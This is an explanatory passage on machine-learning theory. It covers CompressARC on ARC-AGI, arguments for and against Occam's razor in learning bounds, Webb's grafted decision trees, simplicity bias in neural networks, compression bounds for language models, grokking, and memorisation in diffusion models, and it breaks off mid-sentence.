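ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well a system learns new rules from very little data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as extending a line until it meets another. The solver must then produce the output for one more input grid.

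*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) describes a system that applies a two-part code to these puzzles. The system describes grids in terms of objects, and the data part of the code includes bits for every cell that the description gets wrong.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, replaced the search for a model with the training of a small neural network. Their system, CompressARC, starts with random weights for every puzzle and uses no data except the puzzle itself:

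1. The network turns a block of random numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
2. The cost has two parts: the bits needed to specify a particular input block instead of a random one, and the bits needed to correct the known cells.
3. Over 2,000 steps, training adjusts the weights and the input block to reduce the total cost.
4. The missing grid costs nothing, whatever its colours, so the network fills it with the pattern that it found useful for describing the others.

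In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. After training, only four of the 18 parts of the input block still carried information. They included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which are essentially the facts a person would need to solve it. In some repeat runs, one of the four parts lost its information, and the system then usually gave a wrong answer.

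CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle and about 20 minutes of computation. An ordinary image network (a U-Net) trained only on each puzzle's example grids solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, lists CompressARC as the third-prize winner for papers.

Systems that learn from more data score much higher. Liao and Gu list 40.3% for a network trained on many ARC puzzles and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, a large model from 2024, although not all of these scores come from the same set of puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the second version of the benchmark, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The third version uses interactive environments instead of fixed grids. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra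 on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7% in September 2026 under standard conditions, and Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special test setup.

CompressARC's 20% is therefore interesting mainly because it used so little data. The network's design also includes knowledge that did not come from the puzzle being solved, since Liao and Gu built it by hand for ARC with the help of the training puzzles. It treats colours as interchangeable, treats rotated and mirrored grids alike, and has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell.

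The quantity it minimises is not the full description length either, because it leaves out the weights. At 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take 2.4 million bits, about a hundred times as many as eight grids of the maximum size, 30 by 30 cells. The U-Net lacked both the specialised design and the compression objective, so comparing against it cannot separate the effects of the two.

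## Does simplicity make a model more accurate?

The shortest description does not always give the best predictions, as the example with borderline forms showed. Even so, people often treat the results on short descriptions as a proof of Occam's razor, by which they mean that of two models that fit the data equally well, the simpler one will usually be more accurate. The argument has four steps:

1. If two rules fit the same sample, the Occam bound guarantees a lower maximum error for the one with the shorter description.
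2. The shorter rule gets the better guarantee because it is simpler.
3. How simple a rule is depends on the rule, and not on the language someone uses to describe it.
4. In the problems people care about, the rule with the better guarantee usually has the lower error.

Only the statement about guarantees is a theorem. Critics dispute all the others.

### Simple rules or few rules

Length matters in the proof of the Occam bound only because there are few short rules. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, constructs a set of rules that are few but extremely long. He numbers all possible programs from shortest to longest and lets the learner consider only those whose number is *m*^(*m*^*m*) for some prime *m* no larger than the sample size.

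With 1,024 questionnaires there are 172 such primes, and so 172 rules. If one of them fits every label, its error is below 0.8% with 95% confidence, compared with 1.7% for a rule from a list of a million. Yet most of these rules are extremely long programs. The one for *m* = 5 is about 7,300 bits long, and the one for *m* = 7 is about 2.3 million, over 200 times the length of a table that stores the whole sample.

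Although one could call "program number 7^(7^7)" a short description, Shalizi notes that a random set of programs of about the same size would work just as well if someone fixed it before seeing the data. A random long program has no short description in any ordinary language, but its position on the list of 172 takes only 8 bits to state. Any short list fixed in advance gives its members short names in this way, however complicated they are. The theorem therefore supports rules that are short in a code chosen beforehand, and a person might not find those rules simple.

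Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978 about earlier theorems of this kind, remarking that an arbitrary set with the same number of rules would have given identical results (quoted in Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*).

If the strength of a guarantee depends on the number of candidates, the same rule can deserve different amounts of trust depending on how a learner found it. A rule that fits all 1,024 forms has a stronger guarantee if someone proposed it beforehand than if a learner picked it from a million candidates. In *Beyond Occam's Razor* (2000), Domingos applied this idea to a rule learner by estimating each rule's error from the search steps that led to it, which significantly improved the learner's accuracy.

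### A preference for the most complicated rules

In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann based a learning method on the scarcity objection. An Occam algorithm effectively chooses from the C simplest rules, for some number C. Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm chooses from the C most complex rules instead, and the same proof gives it the same guarantee from the same number of examples. He concluded that the theorem does not favour simplicity.

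Both algorithms work only if their restricted list contains a rule that fits the sample. Herrmann argued that nobody can know this in advance, so an Occam algorithm must rely on the tacit assumption that the class is full of rules similar to the hidden one. Under that assumption, any list of C rules would work.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an Occam algorithm does not need the assumption, because its limit on length is by definition at least the length of the hidden rule. A learner that doesn't know this length can start with the shortest rules and try longer ones until it finds one that fits. This works because no description can be shorter than zero bits. The learner couldn't start with the longest descriptions instead, since a rule can have infinitely many descriptions and none of them is the longest.

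An Anti-Occam learner accepts every rule above a certain length, so it is sure to include the hidden rule, but its list of accepted rules is far too long. For the questionnaire, removing the million or so shortest rules from the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible ones changes almost nothing, and the error bound is still a useless 139%.

Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but doubts it is fair to call Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. Shalizi thinks they are well defined but depend on the choice of representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

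Widening the search ensures that the learner eventually reaches the hidden rule, but the guarantee on its error is useful only if the learner gets there early. If the hidden rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees only that a learner with 1,024 examples will have an error below 68%. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁴⁷ of the possible rules for the questionnaire have a description of 1,000 bits or less. Any other ordering of the rules would also put only a tiny share of them near the front. Ordering by length therefore helps when the hidden rule is one of the few short ones, and the theorem cannot establish that it is.

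Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to believe simpler rules, and they say that any other discrete quantity with a natural lower limit could in principle replace length. They claim that length is a convenient way to organise a search when little is known about the problem. They read the passages about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues as "decorative prose", which gives technical work a broader context without being part of the result.

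### Simplicity depends on the language

Changing the code used to describe a rule can change the guaranteed bound on its error, but not its actual error. Webb (1996) notes in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* that "age from 20 to 40" and "age from 20 to 30, or from 30 to 40" describe the same rule, so they are equally accurate despite their different lengths.

Changing the language can also reverse which of two rules is simpler. Suppose a clerk rewrites each eleven-question questionnaire so that each new answer records whether the old answers up to and including that question contain an odd number of yeses. No information is lost, because anyone can recover the old answers from the new ones. But parity, which depended on all eleven old answers, now depends only on the last new one, while the rule "the label is the old answer to question 2" now requires comparing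 new answers 1 and 2.

The rewriting also helps nearest neighbours. Two forms that differ in one new answer have the same parity unless that answer is the last one, so 1-NN on the rewritten forms is wrong on about 9% of unseen forms instead of 99.6%. The choice of language affects a short-rule learner much as the choice of distance affects nearest neighbours.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that this dependence is unavoidable because learning depends on the representation. Suppose the label is yes if a form contains every answer on at least one of three lists. Finding three such lists that fit a sample is as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. But the problem becomes easy if the program can use longer rules, because every such rule can also be written as a long list of requirements, each satisfied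 by any one of at most three answers. For eleven questions there are at most 22³ = 10,648 possible requirements, so a program can start with all of them and drop each one that a "yes" example violates.

The number of adjustable parameters in a model is not a neutral measure of simplicity either. Sterkenburg cites the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has one adjustable parameter, α. Suppose each point is labelled by whether the curve is above or below zero there. For any sample size, there are points that these curves can label in every possible way, so the family has infinite capacity.

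### No preference wins everywhere

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that no preference among models works in general, including a preference for simple ones, whatever language is used to measure simplicity. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs. Schaffer called this a conservation law for generalisation performance, and it is one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

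In the questionnaire example, one learner returns the shortest rule that fits its sample. A second learner finds the same rule but reverses its answer on every unseen form. If the hidden rule is majority and both learners find it, the first is right on every unseen form and the second is always wrong. But another possible rule agrees with majority on the 806 forms in the sample and disagrees with it on the other 1,242. If that is the hidden rule, the learners receive the same examples, and the second is right on every unseen form. Each learner's accuracy on unseen forms, averaged over all possible rules, is 50%.

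Critics of the razor have used these theorems to argue that simplicity cannot be a sign of accuracy. Pedro Domingos pointed out in 1999 that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate.

However, averaging over every possible labelling gives almost all the weight to labellings with no pattern, and people rarely train programs on those. Webb, a critic of the razor, makes this point too. People who define a learning task choose inputs they think are related to the label, so a program's failure on patternless labellings matters little in practice.

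The theorems therefore rule out a proof that simplicity improves accuracy regardless of what the world is like. Simplicity may still help on the problems people actually choose, but finding out takes experiments.

### Two razors

Domingos separated two claims that are both called Occam's razor. He accepted the first, that if two models are equally accurate on new data, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. People can understand a short rule, check it and explain it to others.

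The other claim is that the simpler of two models with the same training error is preferable because it is likely to be more accurate on new data. Domingos rejected this claim on theoretical and empirical grounds.

Few people dispute the first razor. Webb also accepts that simple rules are easier to understand, communicate and use. The first razor can justify replacing a store of examples with a rule that predicts equally well, but it is not evidence that the rule will predict better.

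### Making trees bigger

Webb tested the second razor on decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether blood pressure is above 140, and each path ends in a leaf with a label. C4.5, a widely used program for building these trees, stops adding tests once the tree fits the training examples adequately. As a result, a leaf often covers regions with no training examples, and C4.5 gives those regions the leaf's label.

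Webb's program, C4.5X, reconsiders the empty regions. In an example with two measurements, A and B, C4.5 labels every input with A up to 5 as positive, because all three training examples there are positive. None of them has B above 5. But all five training examples with B above 5, which lie elsewhere, are negative. For an input with A up to 5 and B above 5, the program compares the two sources of evidence with the formula

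(examples with the label + 1) / (all examples + 2)

This gives 4/5 = 0.80 for positive and 6/7 = 0.86 for negative, so the program adds a branch that labels the region negative. Webb called this grafting. The new tree is larger but labels every training example as before, so the second razor implies it should usually do worse on new data.

Webb used 13 public datasets, mostly medical, and split each one at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The experiment covered both C4.5's full trees and its pruned ones, from which C4.5 removes branches that seem not to improve accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the datasets, with the average number of nodes (questions and leaves) in brackets:

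| Dataset | Full tree | Full, grafted | Pruned tree | Pruned, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 72.8% (67) | 74.4% (100) | 74.1% (45) | 74.8% (68) |
| Credit rating | 82.2% (118) | 83.0% (178) | 84.1% (51) | 84.6% (78) |
| Glass type | 74.0% (43) | 75.3% (70) | 74.4% (37) | 75.4% (61) |
| Diabetes | 70.2% (165) | 71.3% (239) | 72.2% (112) | 72.8% (164) |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51% (29) | 99.46% (48) | 99.51% (24) | 99.46% (37) |

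Grafting usually increased tree size by about half. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a significant gain in accuracy and two a significant loss, both on the hypothyroid data. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of individual results, because the 100 splits of a dataset share most of their examples. But average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, for both full and pruned trees.

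Webb's figures also contain evidence in favour of smaller trees. Pruning raised C4.5's accuracy on nine datasets, made no visible difference on three and lowered it on one. On the credit-rating data, pruning more than halved the size of the tree and raised accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for grafting. This does not contradict Webb's result, which concerns models that fit the training data equally well, because a pruned tree fits less closely than a full one. Pruning removes branches that may only fit noise, while grafting changes the predicted labels in regions with no training examples.

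Webb concedes that the experiment does not support complexity for its own sake, and that pruning and grafting both have a role. According to the summaries on Webb's page *Occam's razor in machine learning*, a 1997 study found that using the two together gave the best general accuracy. A 1999 version of grafting kept the reduction in error while producing much smaller trees, which means much of the complexity added in 1996 was unnecessary.

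Grafting and nearest-neighbour methods both rely on the assumption that similar inputs usually have the same label. In Webb's experiment, this assumption led to better predictions in regions with no training examples than a preference for short trees did.

Webb also reviews earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani found in 1994 that, on several artificial problems, the smallest trees that fit the data were less accurate than slightly larger ones. Murphy later showed that a preference for small or larger trees did well when it matched the size of tree needed to express the hidden rule. Robert Holte found in 1993 that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of complex trees on a number of public datasets, but never beat them.

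### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, so it is more complex than any of its members. In the benchmark of tabular data, ensembling raised the best ratings of *k*-NN, the linear model, ModernNCA and CatBoost. According to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, people mostly ignored the conflict between the success of ensembles and the expectation that simpler models generalise better for a long time.

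Boosting gives a cleaner test of whether simpler models are more accurate. It adds trees one at a time, each concentrating on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and takes a weighted vote. In a letter-recognition experiment, Robert Schapire and colleagues reported in 1998 that the vote fitted the training data perfectly after five trees, with an error of 8.4% on new letters. After 1,000 trees, the training error was still zero and the error on new letters had fallen to 3.1%.

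Schapire and colleagues explained this by the size of the majority in the vote, which kept growing after the training error reached zero. They proved a bound on the error that depends on the size of these majorities and the complexity of the individual trees, but not on the number of trees. A defender of Occam's razor can therefore argue that the number of trees is the wrong measure of an ensemble's complexity. This defence requires choosing a measure of simplicity that agrees with the results, and here the researchers found one only after the experiments had contradicted the obvious measure.

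### Simplicity as the price of a guarantee

Sterkenburg defends the razor without claiming that simple rules are more likely to be true or more accurate. The defence has two premises:

1. To have a guarantee that learning will be reliable, one must keep the class of candidate rules simple.
2. One should aim to have such a guarantee.

"Simple" here means that the class has a low capacity. The learner in question picks the rule with the lowest training error from the class, a method called empirical risk minimisation. If the class has capacity *d* and the sample has *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every rule in the class is within

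ε = *c* × √((*d* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*)

of its true error, where *c* is a constant. It follows that the chosen rule's error is at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the class. As in the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, such guarantees are possible for every source if and only if the capacity is finite, so the first premise is a theorem.

This defence accepts the scarcity objection. Sterkenburg treats simplicity as a property of the whole class, so a class of 172 extremely complex programs counts as simple because its capacity is at most 7. Capacity also avoids most of the problem with languages, because it depends only on which labellings the rules can produce, not on the language used to describe the rules.

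The second premise is the weaker one, as Sterkenburg acknowledges. A class with a single rule would give the strongest guarantee, but it would leave nothing to learn. The guarantee is also only that the learner finds nearly the best rule in the class, and that rule may be poor. Knowledge of the problem is usually a reason to choose a larger class, and modern machine learning mostly uses very large ones.

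### Trading fit for simplicity

In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to large classes through structural risk minimisation, a method that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s. The user divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, each with a finite capacity *d*ᵢ, and gives each a weight *w*ᵢ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then picks the rule that minimises

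training error + *c* × √((*d*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*)

The second term penalises classes with a high capacity or a low weight. Suppose there are 100 classes with capacities from 1 to 100 and equal weights, δ is 0.05 and, for simplicity, *c* is 1. The best rule in the class with capacity 5 has a training error of 12%, and the best rule in the class with capacity 60 has 9%.

| Sample size | Capacity 5: error + penalty | Capacity 60: error + penalty | Choice |
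|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% + 3.5% = 15.5% | 9% + 8.2% = 17.2% | capacity 5 |
| 100,000 | 12% + 1.1% = 13.1% | 9% + 2.6% = 11.6% | capacity 60 |

With less data, the method selects a simpler class even if it fits the data less well, but as the amount of data grows, the penalties for complexity shrink and the method selects the class that fits better.

The argument has the same form as before. We should aim for guarantees of this kind for a large class, and getting them requires giving up some fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg points out gaps in both premises.

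The first is not fully proved. Sterkenburg proves that simply minimising the training error cannot give these guarantees for any class of infinite capacity. The proof does not rule out every other method, and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, may be able to give them.

The problem with the second premise is that the guarantee depends on how the user divides the class. The guarantee is strong if the best rule is in an early subclass and weak if it is in a late one. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022. Their bounds favoured structural risk minimisation when the truth lay in the simple class and plain error minimisation when it lay in the complex one. The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific facts about the subject. On that view, the razor works only where someone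 has already assumed that the truth is simple.

Sterkenburg answers that the trade-off is a good bet even without that assumption, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. In the example with 100 classes and 10,000 examples, the term that governs the guarantee is 0.101 for plain error minimisation over the whole class. With structural risk minimisation, it falls to 0.057 if the best rule is in the class with capacity 25, and rises only to 0.104 if the best rule is in the last class.

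An unlucky choice of classes still gives a weak guarantee, but the user can usually tell. For early classes, the training error is a reliable estimate of the true error, so a high training error there shows that the classes suit the problem badly. If the method chooses a rule from a very late class, that is also a warning. In either case the user can choose different classes.

A weaker guarantee, that the error approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, does not require any of this, but it is easy to meet. *k*-NN meets it if *k* grows at a suitable rate. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even a lookup table that gives a fixed answer for new inputs meets it, because the table eventually contains nearly every input the source is likely to produce.

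In the note *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi writes that experience contradicts any hope that the truth is simple. The philosopher Kevin Kelly offers another defence of simplicity, arguing that someone who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence will reach the truth faster than someone who adds unnecessary complications. Shalizi finds this promising but says that the proofs so far depend on less than compelling definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

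Sterkenburg's argument applies to prediction from a stable source and does not cover choosing between scientific theories. It also does not explain why some very large models generalise well with no explicit penalty for complexity.

### A preference for simple functions in neural networks

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so their capacity cannot explain why they predict well. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kinds of functions the networks tend to produce.

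They used questionnaires with seven yes/no questions. Such a questionnaire can be filled in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible labellings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They wrote each labelling as a string of 128 bits and measured its complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which many file compressors use. Then they took a network with ten layers of 40 units, set its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded which labelling it produced each time.

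With weights of ordinary size, the probability that a random network produced a given labelling fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the labelling's complexity. The number of labellings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to produce a labelling of any given complexity. A learner that picked labellings uniformly at random would almost always produce a very complex one.

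The researchers weakened this preference by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest labellings were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average labelling, but this was not enough to offset the increase in the number of labellings with complexity. For example, if the number of labellings with complexity K grew as 2^K and the probability of each fell only as 2^(−0.8K), their total probability would grow as 2^(0.2K). Labellings with complexity 120 would then be a million times more likely in total than those with complexity 20.

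They then trained both kinds of network to fit the labels of 64 forms and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each hidden rule. They also simulated an unbiased learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ labellings that fit the training forms.

- When the hidden rule was simple, the networks with ordinary weights made far fewer errors than those with wide weights.
- When the hidden rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.
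- The unbiased learner did no better than chance, whatever the hidden rule.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 forms and discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. When this limit was below the complexity of the hidden rule, the learners typically could not fit the data. As the limit rose above that level, the unbiased learner's error increased steadily, much as the Occam bound does. The limit made little difference to the networks with ordinary weights, because they rarely produced complex solutions. Their preference among rules therefore controlled error in the way that classical theory expects a small class of rules to.

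The experiment is unusually direct because it varies the strength of the preference while keeping the network's layout the same. But it is a small model system, and Mingard and colleagues describe the network with wide weights as somewhat artificial. They address why networks with so many weights generalise at all, which they distinguish from why one successful network is slightly better than another.

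Their measure of complexity is also only a stand-in for the length of the shortest program. Parity has a very short program, yet it is extremely hard for ordinary networks to learn when it depends on many questions, so a rule with a short program is not always easy for networks to learn.

Mingard and colleagues accept that, averaged over all possible labellings, their networks do as badly as the unbiased learner. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude from this that the networks can learn only an exponentially small share of the possible labellings, and that they succeed because the data people care about mostly comes from that share. They see the reason for this as the key question for AI, and a theorem about learning cannot answer it.

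## Memorising and generalising inside large neural networks

A large neural network usually has enough weights to store its whole training set, but training can also teach it a general rule. The same network can therefore act as a rote learner or a compact model, and often it does some of both.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. They trained it once with the real labels and again with each photograph given a random label from the ten classes, leaving all the settings unchanged.

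The network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels both learned to reproduce the label of every training photograph. On new photographs, the first was right 85.75% of the time and the second 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Random labels took only a few times longer to fit. The same network design could even fit images made of pure noise.

The theory of the time attributed good predictions to the limited capacity of a class of rules. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a network with a simple class of rules would have failed to fit the random labels. The two runs also used the same class of rules, so no property of the class alone can explain why only one generalised.

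The usual ways of restraining a network did not explain why it generalised either. Two of these are weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and random cropping of the photographs. With both, the network was right on 89.05% of new photographs, but most of that accuracy did not depend on them. A larger Inception network still fitted about 90% of random ImageNet labels with such restraints in place.

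Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had.

Later work gave several partial answers to the puzzle. One is that networks are biased towards simple functions, and another is that fitting a few noisy labels can be harmless. A third uses the Occam bound, which depends on how briefly a trained network can be described, regardless of how many weights it has.

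### Error bounds for compressed networks

At 32 bits each, 1.65 million weights take about 53 million bits. For a rule that fits 50,000 examples, the Occam bound then guarantees an error of at most 73,000%, which is useless. To guarantee 14%, roughly the network's real error, the whole network would need a description of about 10,000 bits.

A network that fits random labels almost certainly has no short description, because anyone with the photographs and the network could recover the labels, which take 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The best possible bound on its test error is therefore about 230%. Description length can distinguish this network from one trained on the correct labels, although capacity cannot.

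It is hard to find a short description of a network that works well. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) encodes only the difference between the random starting weights and the trained ones, because anyone decoding the description can regenerate the starting weights. To shorten the description further, training adjusts only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed formula computes the changes to all the weights. Together with a second compression technique, this gave the first non-trivial generalisation bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million weights. Larger models compressed the data better and got better bounds, which is evidence against the idea that they merely repeat more of their training text.

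According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these bounds covered only heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. They also counted each document as one example, which made the sample small. The 2024 paper counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead and obtained nontrivial bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. A nontrivial bound can still be far above the true error, so these results explain only part of why the models predict well.

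### Grokking

In some experiments a network first memorises its training data and much later switches to a general rule, a phenomenon called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on arithmetic tables.

One table was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The answer to *a*/*b* is the number *c* for which *b* × *c* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were close together.

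A nearest-neighbour method that counts differing symbols fails on this table, much as it does on parity. Unless *a* is zero, changing either *a* or *b* alone changes the answer, so the closest stored entries all have the wrong answer for the new input.

The network fitted the half of the table it was trained on in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

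The time a network takes to switch from memorising to generalising depends heavily on the amount of training data. When a network trained on 25–30% of a table of combined reorderings of five objects, removing each further percentage point of the table increased the number of steps it needed to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the training time by between five and eight. With much larger shares of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more or less together. On some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training time, even with 95% of the table.

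Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out the rule such a network learns for addition. The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and combines the angles with trigonometric formulas. Passing the top of the clock corresponds to starting again from zero. The same rule applies to every entry, so it also works for entries the network never saw.

### Why the general rule replaces the table

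A network that already fits its training data can still lower its training loss by giving the right answers more confidently. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training therefore favours whichever circuit, or mechanism inside the network, produces confident answers with smaller weights.

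Their explanation needs three things:

- One circuit stores the training table, and another computes the general rule.
- The general circuit needs smaller weights for the same confidence.
- The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

The memorising circuit appears first and fits the training data. As the generalising circuit grows, training shifts weight towards it, and accuracy on new entries rises.

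The general circuit needs smaller weights than the storing circuit only when there is enough data. Each new entry adds to what the storing circuit must hold, but the general rule already covers it. Suppose the storing circuit has a penalty of 1 unit per entry and the general circuit has a penalty of 2,000 units in total. The storing circuit has the lower penalty with 1,000 entries, and the general circuit has the lower penalty with 6,000. The minimum description length principle has the same crossover, with the penalty measured in bits instead of the size of the weights.

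Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to test how the number of training entries affects the size of the weights a network needs. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to give equally confident answers as the number of entries grew. For networks that used the general rule, the number of entries did not affect the size of the weights needed.

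The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, that a network that had already learned the general rule would go back to storing entries if trained further on a small part of the table. In experiments, accuracy on the rest of the table fell sharply to nearly zero when the number of training entries was below a certain threshold. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which changes the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 entries, near the predicted crossover, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83%.

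The main weakness of this explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay, as in the million-step run on division. Varma and colleagues accept that the explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards small weights.

### Tests of the weight explanation

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the view that the size of a network's weights is part of what moves it from memorising to generalising, but not the whole cause. Size is usually measured by the norm based on the sum of the squared weights. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 tracked runs had a noticeable delay before generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised, and the runs in which it shrank faster generalised sooner.

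Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first found the weight norm at which a network usually switched to the general rule. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at between 0.85 and 1.15 times that value. The network generalised at every setting, but each additional 10% of norm roughly doubled the time it took. The effect changed in networks that use layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in Transformers, because the size of the weights then has less influence on the output.

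A network can learn the rule while its norm rises, and reducing the norm is not enough to produce the rule. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), researchers added a training signal based on the true structure of the task, and the fastest network generalised 2.75 times sooner than without it. The signal raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When they imposed the same sequence of norms on ordinary training, none of 15 networks generalised.

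Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute the weight-decay explanation. They trained networks on only 20% of the table for arithmetic modulo 107. With ordinary training, the networks did not generalise within 30,000 steps. Networks trained to imitate the outputs of another network that had already learned the rule modulo 113 generalised quickly, without weight decay and while the norm of their weights rose. But the imitated network supplied information about the rule, so the result does not show how a network finds a rule by itself.

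### Why small networks can skip memorisation

A network may have room for the whole table and still never store it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained Transformers of many sizes on modular division. They also measured how long each size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Let *f* be the share of a network's storage capacity that the table would fill. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise it was approximately

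12 × e^(11.1 *f*)

This gives about 37 passes if the table fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if it fills half. A small network memorises slowly and may find the rule first. Grokking became consistent at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than finding the rule.

From these measurements, Song and Ye predicted that no network size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168, because the larger tables would give the rule an advantage. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

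Grokking is most likely when a network is large and its data are scarce. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced it with images, language and molecules, where it does not normally happen, by starting training with unusually large weights. Varma and colleagues note that in ordinary tasks a network probably learns many mechanisms at different speeds, so no single switch from memorising to generalising stands out.

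### Diffusion models as Parzen windows

Grokking networks first memorise their training data and later learn a general rule. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, risk going from a general rule to memorisation. During training, a program adds random noise to each training image, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the network's predictions.

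In the usual description, the noisy version of an image at noise level *t* is

noisy image = e^(−*t*) × image + √(1 − e^(−2*t*)) × random noise

If the training set has *n* images, there is an exact formula for the predictions that minimise the training objective. The distribution of noisy images is a Parzen estimate with a Gaussian bump on each training image (shrunk by e^(−*t*)) and a bandwidth of √(1 − e^(−2*t*)). The best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image *x* is the Nadaraya–Watson formula again, with whole images in place of labels:

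clean image(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = e^(−D*ᵢ* / (2(1 − e^(−2*t*))))

Here D*ᵢ* is the squared distance from *x* to the shrunken *i*-th training image. At high noise levels the bandwidth is wide and the guess is a blurry average of many images. At *t* = 0.01, the squared bandwidth is about 0.02, so a training image whose squared distance is smaller than another's by 1 gets about 90 billion times the weight. As the noise goes to zero, the formula becomes 1-NN, and the program outputs a copy of a training image.

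A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only retrieve its training examples, and do so slowly. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that users of ordinary Parzen windows avoid this by choosing a suitable bandwidth. In a diffusion model the bandwidth has to shrink to zero by the end of sampling, so something else must prevent copying.

### What keeps diffusion models from copying

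One reason diffusion models don't memorise their training data is that training stops long before it reaches the exact optimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 pixels square. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was, roughly, at least three times closer to one training photograph than to any other.

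The network produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began much later, after about 300 steps per photograph:

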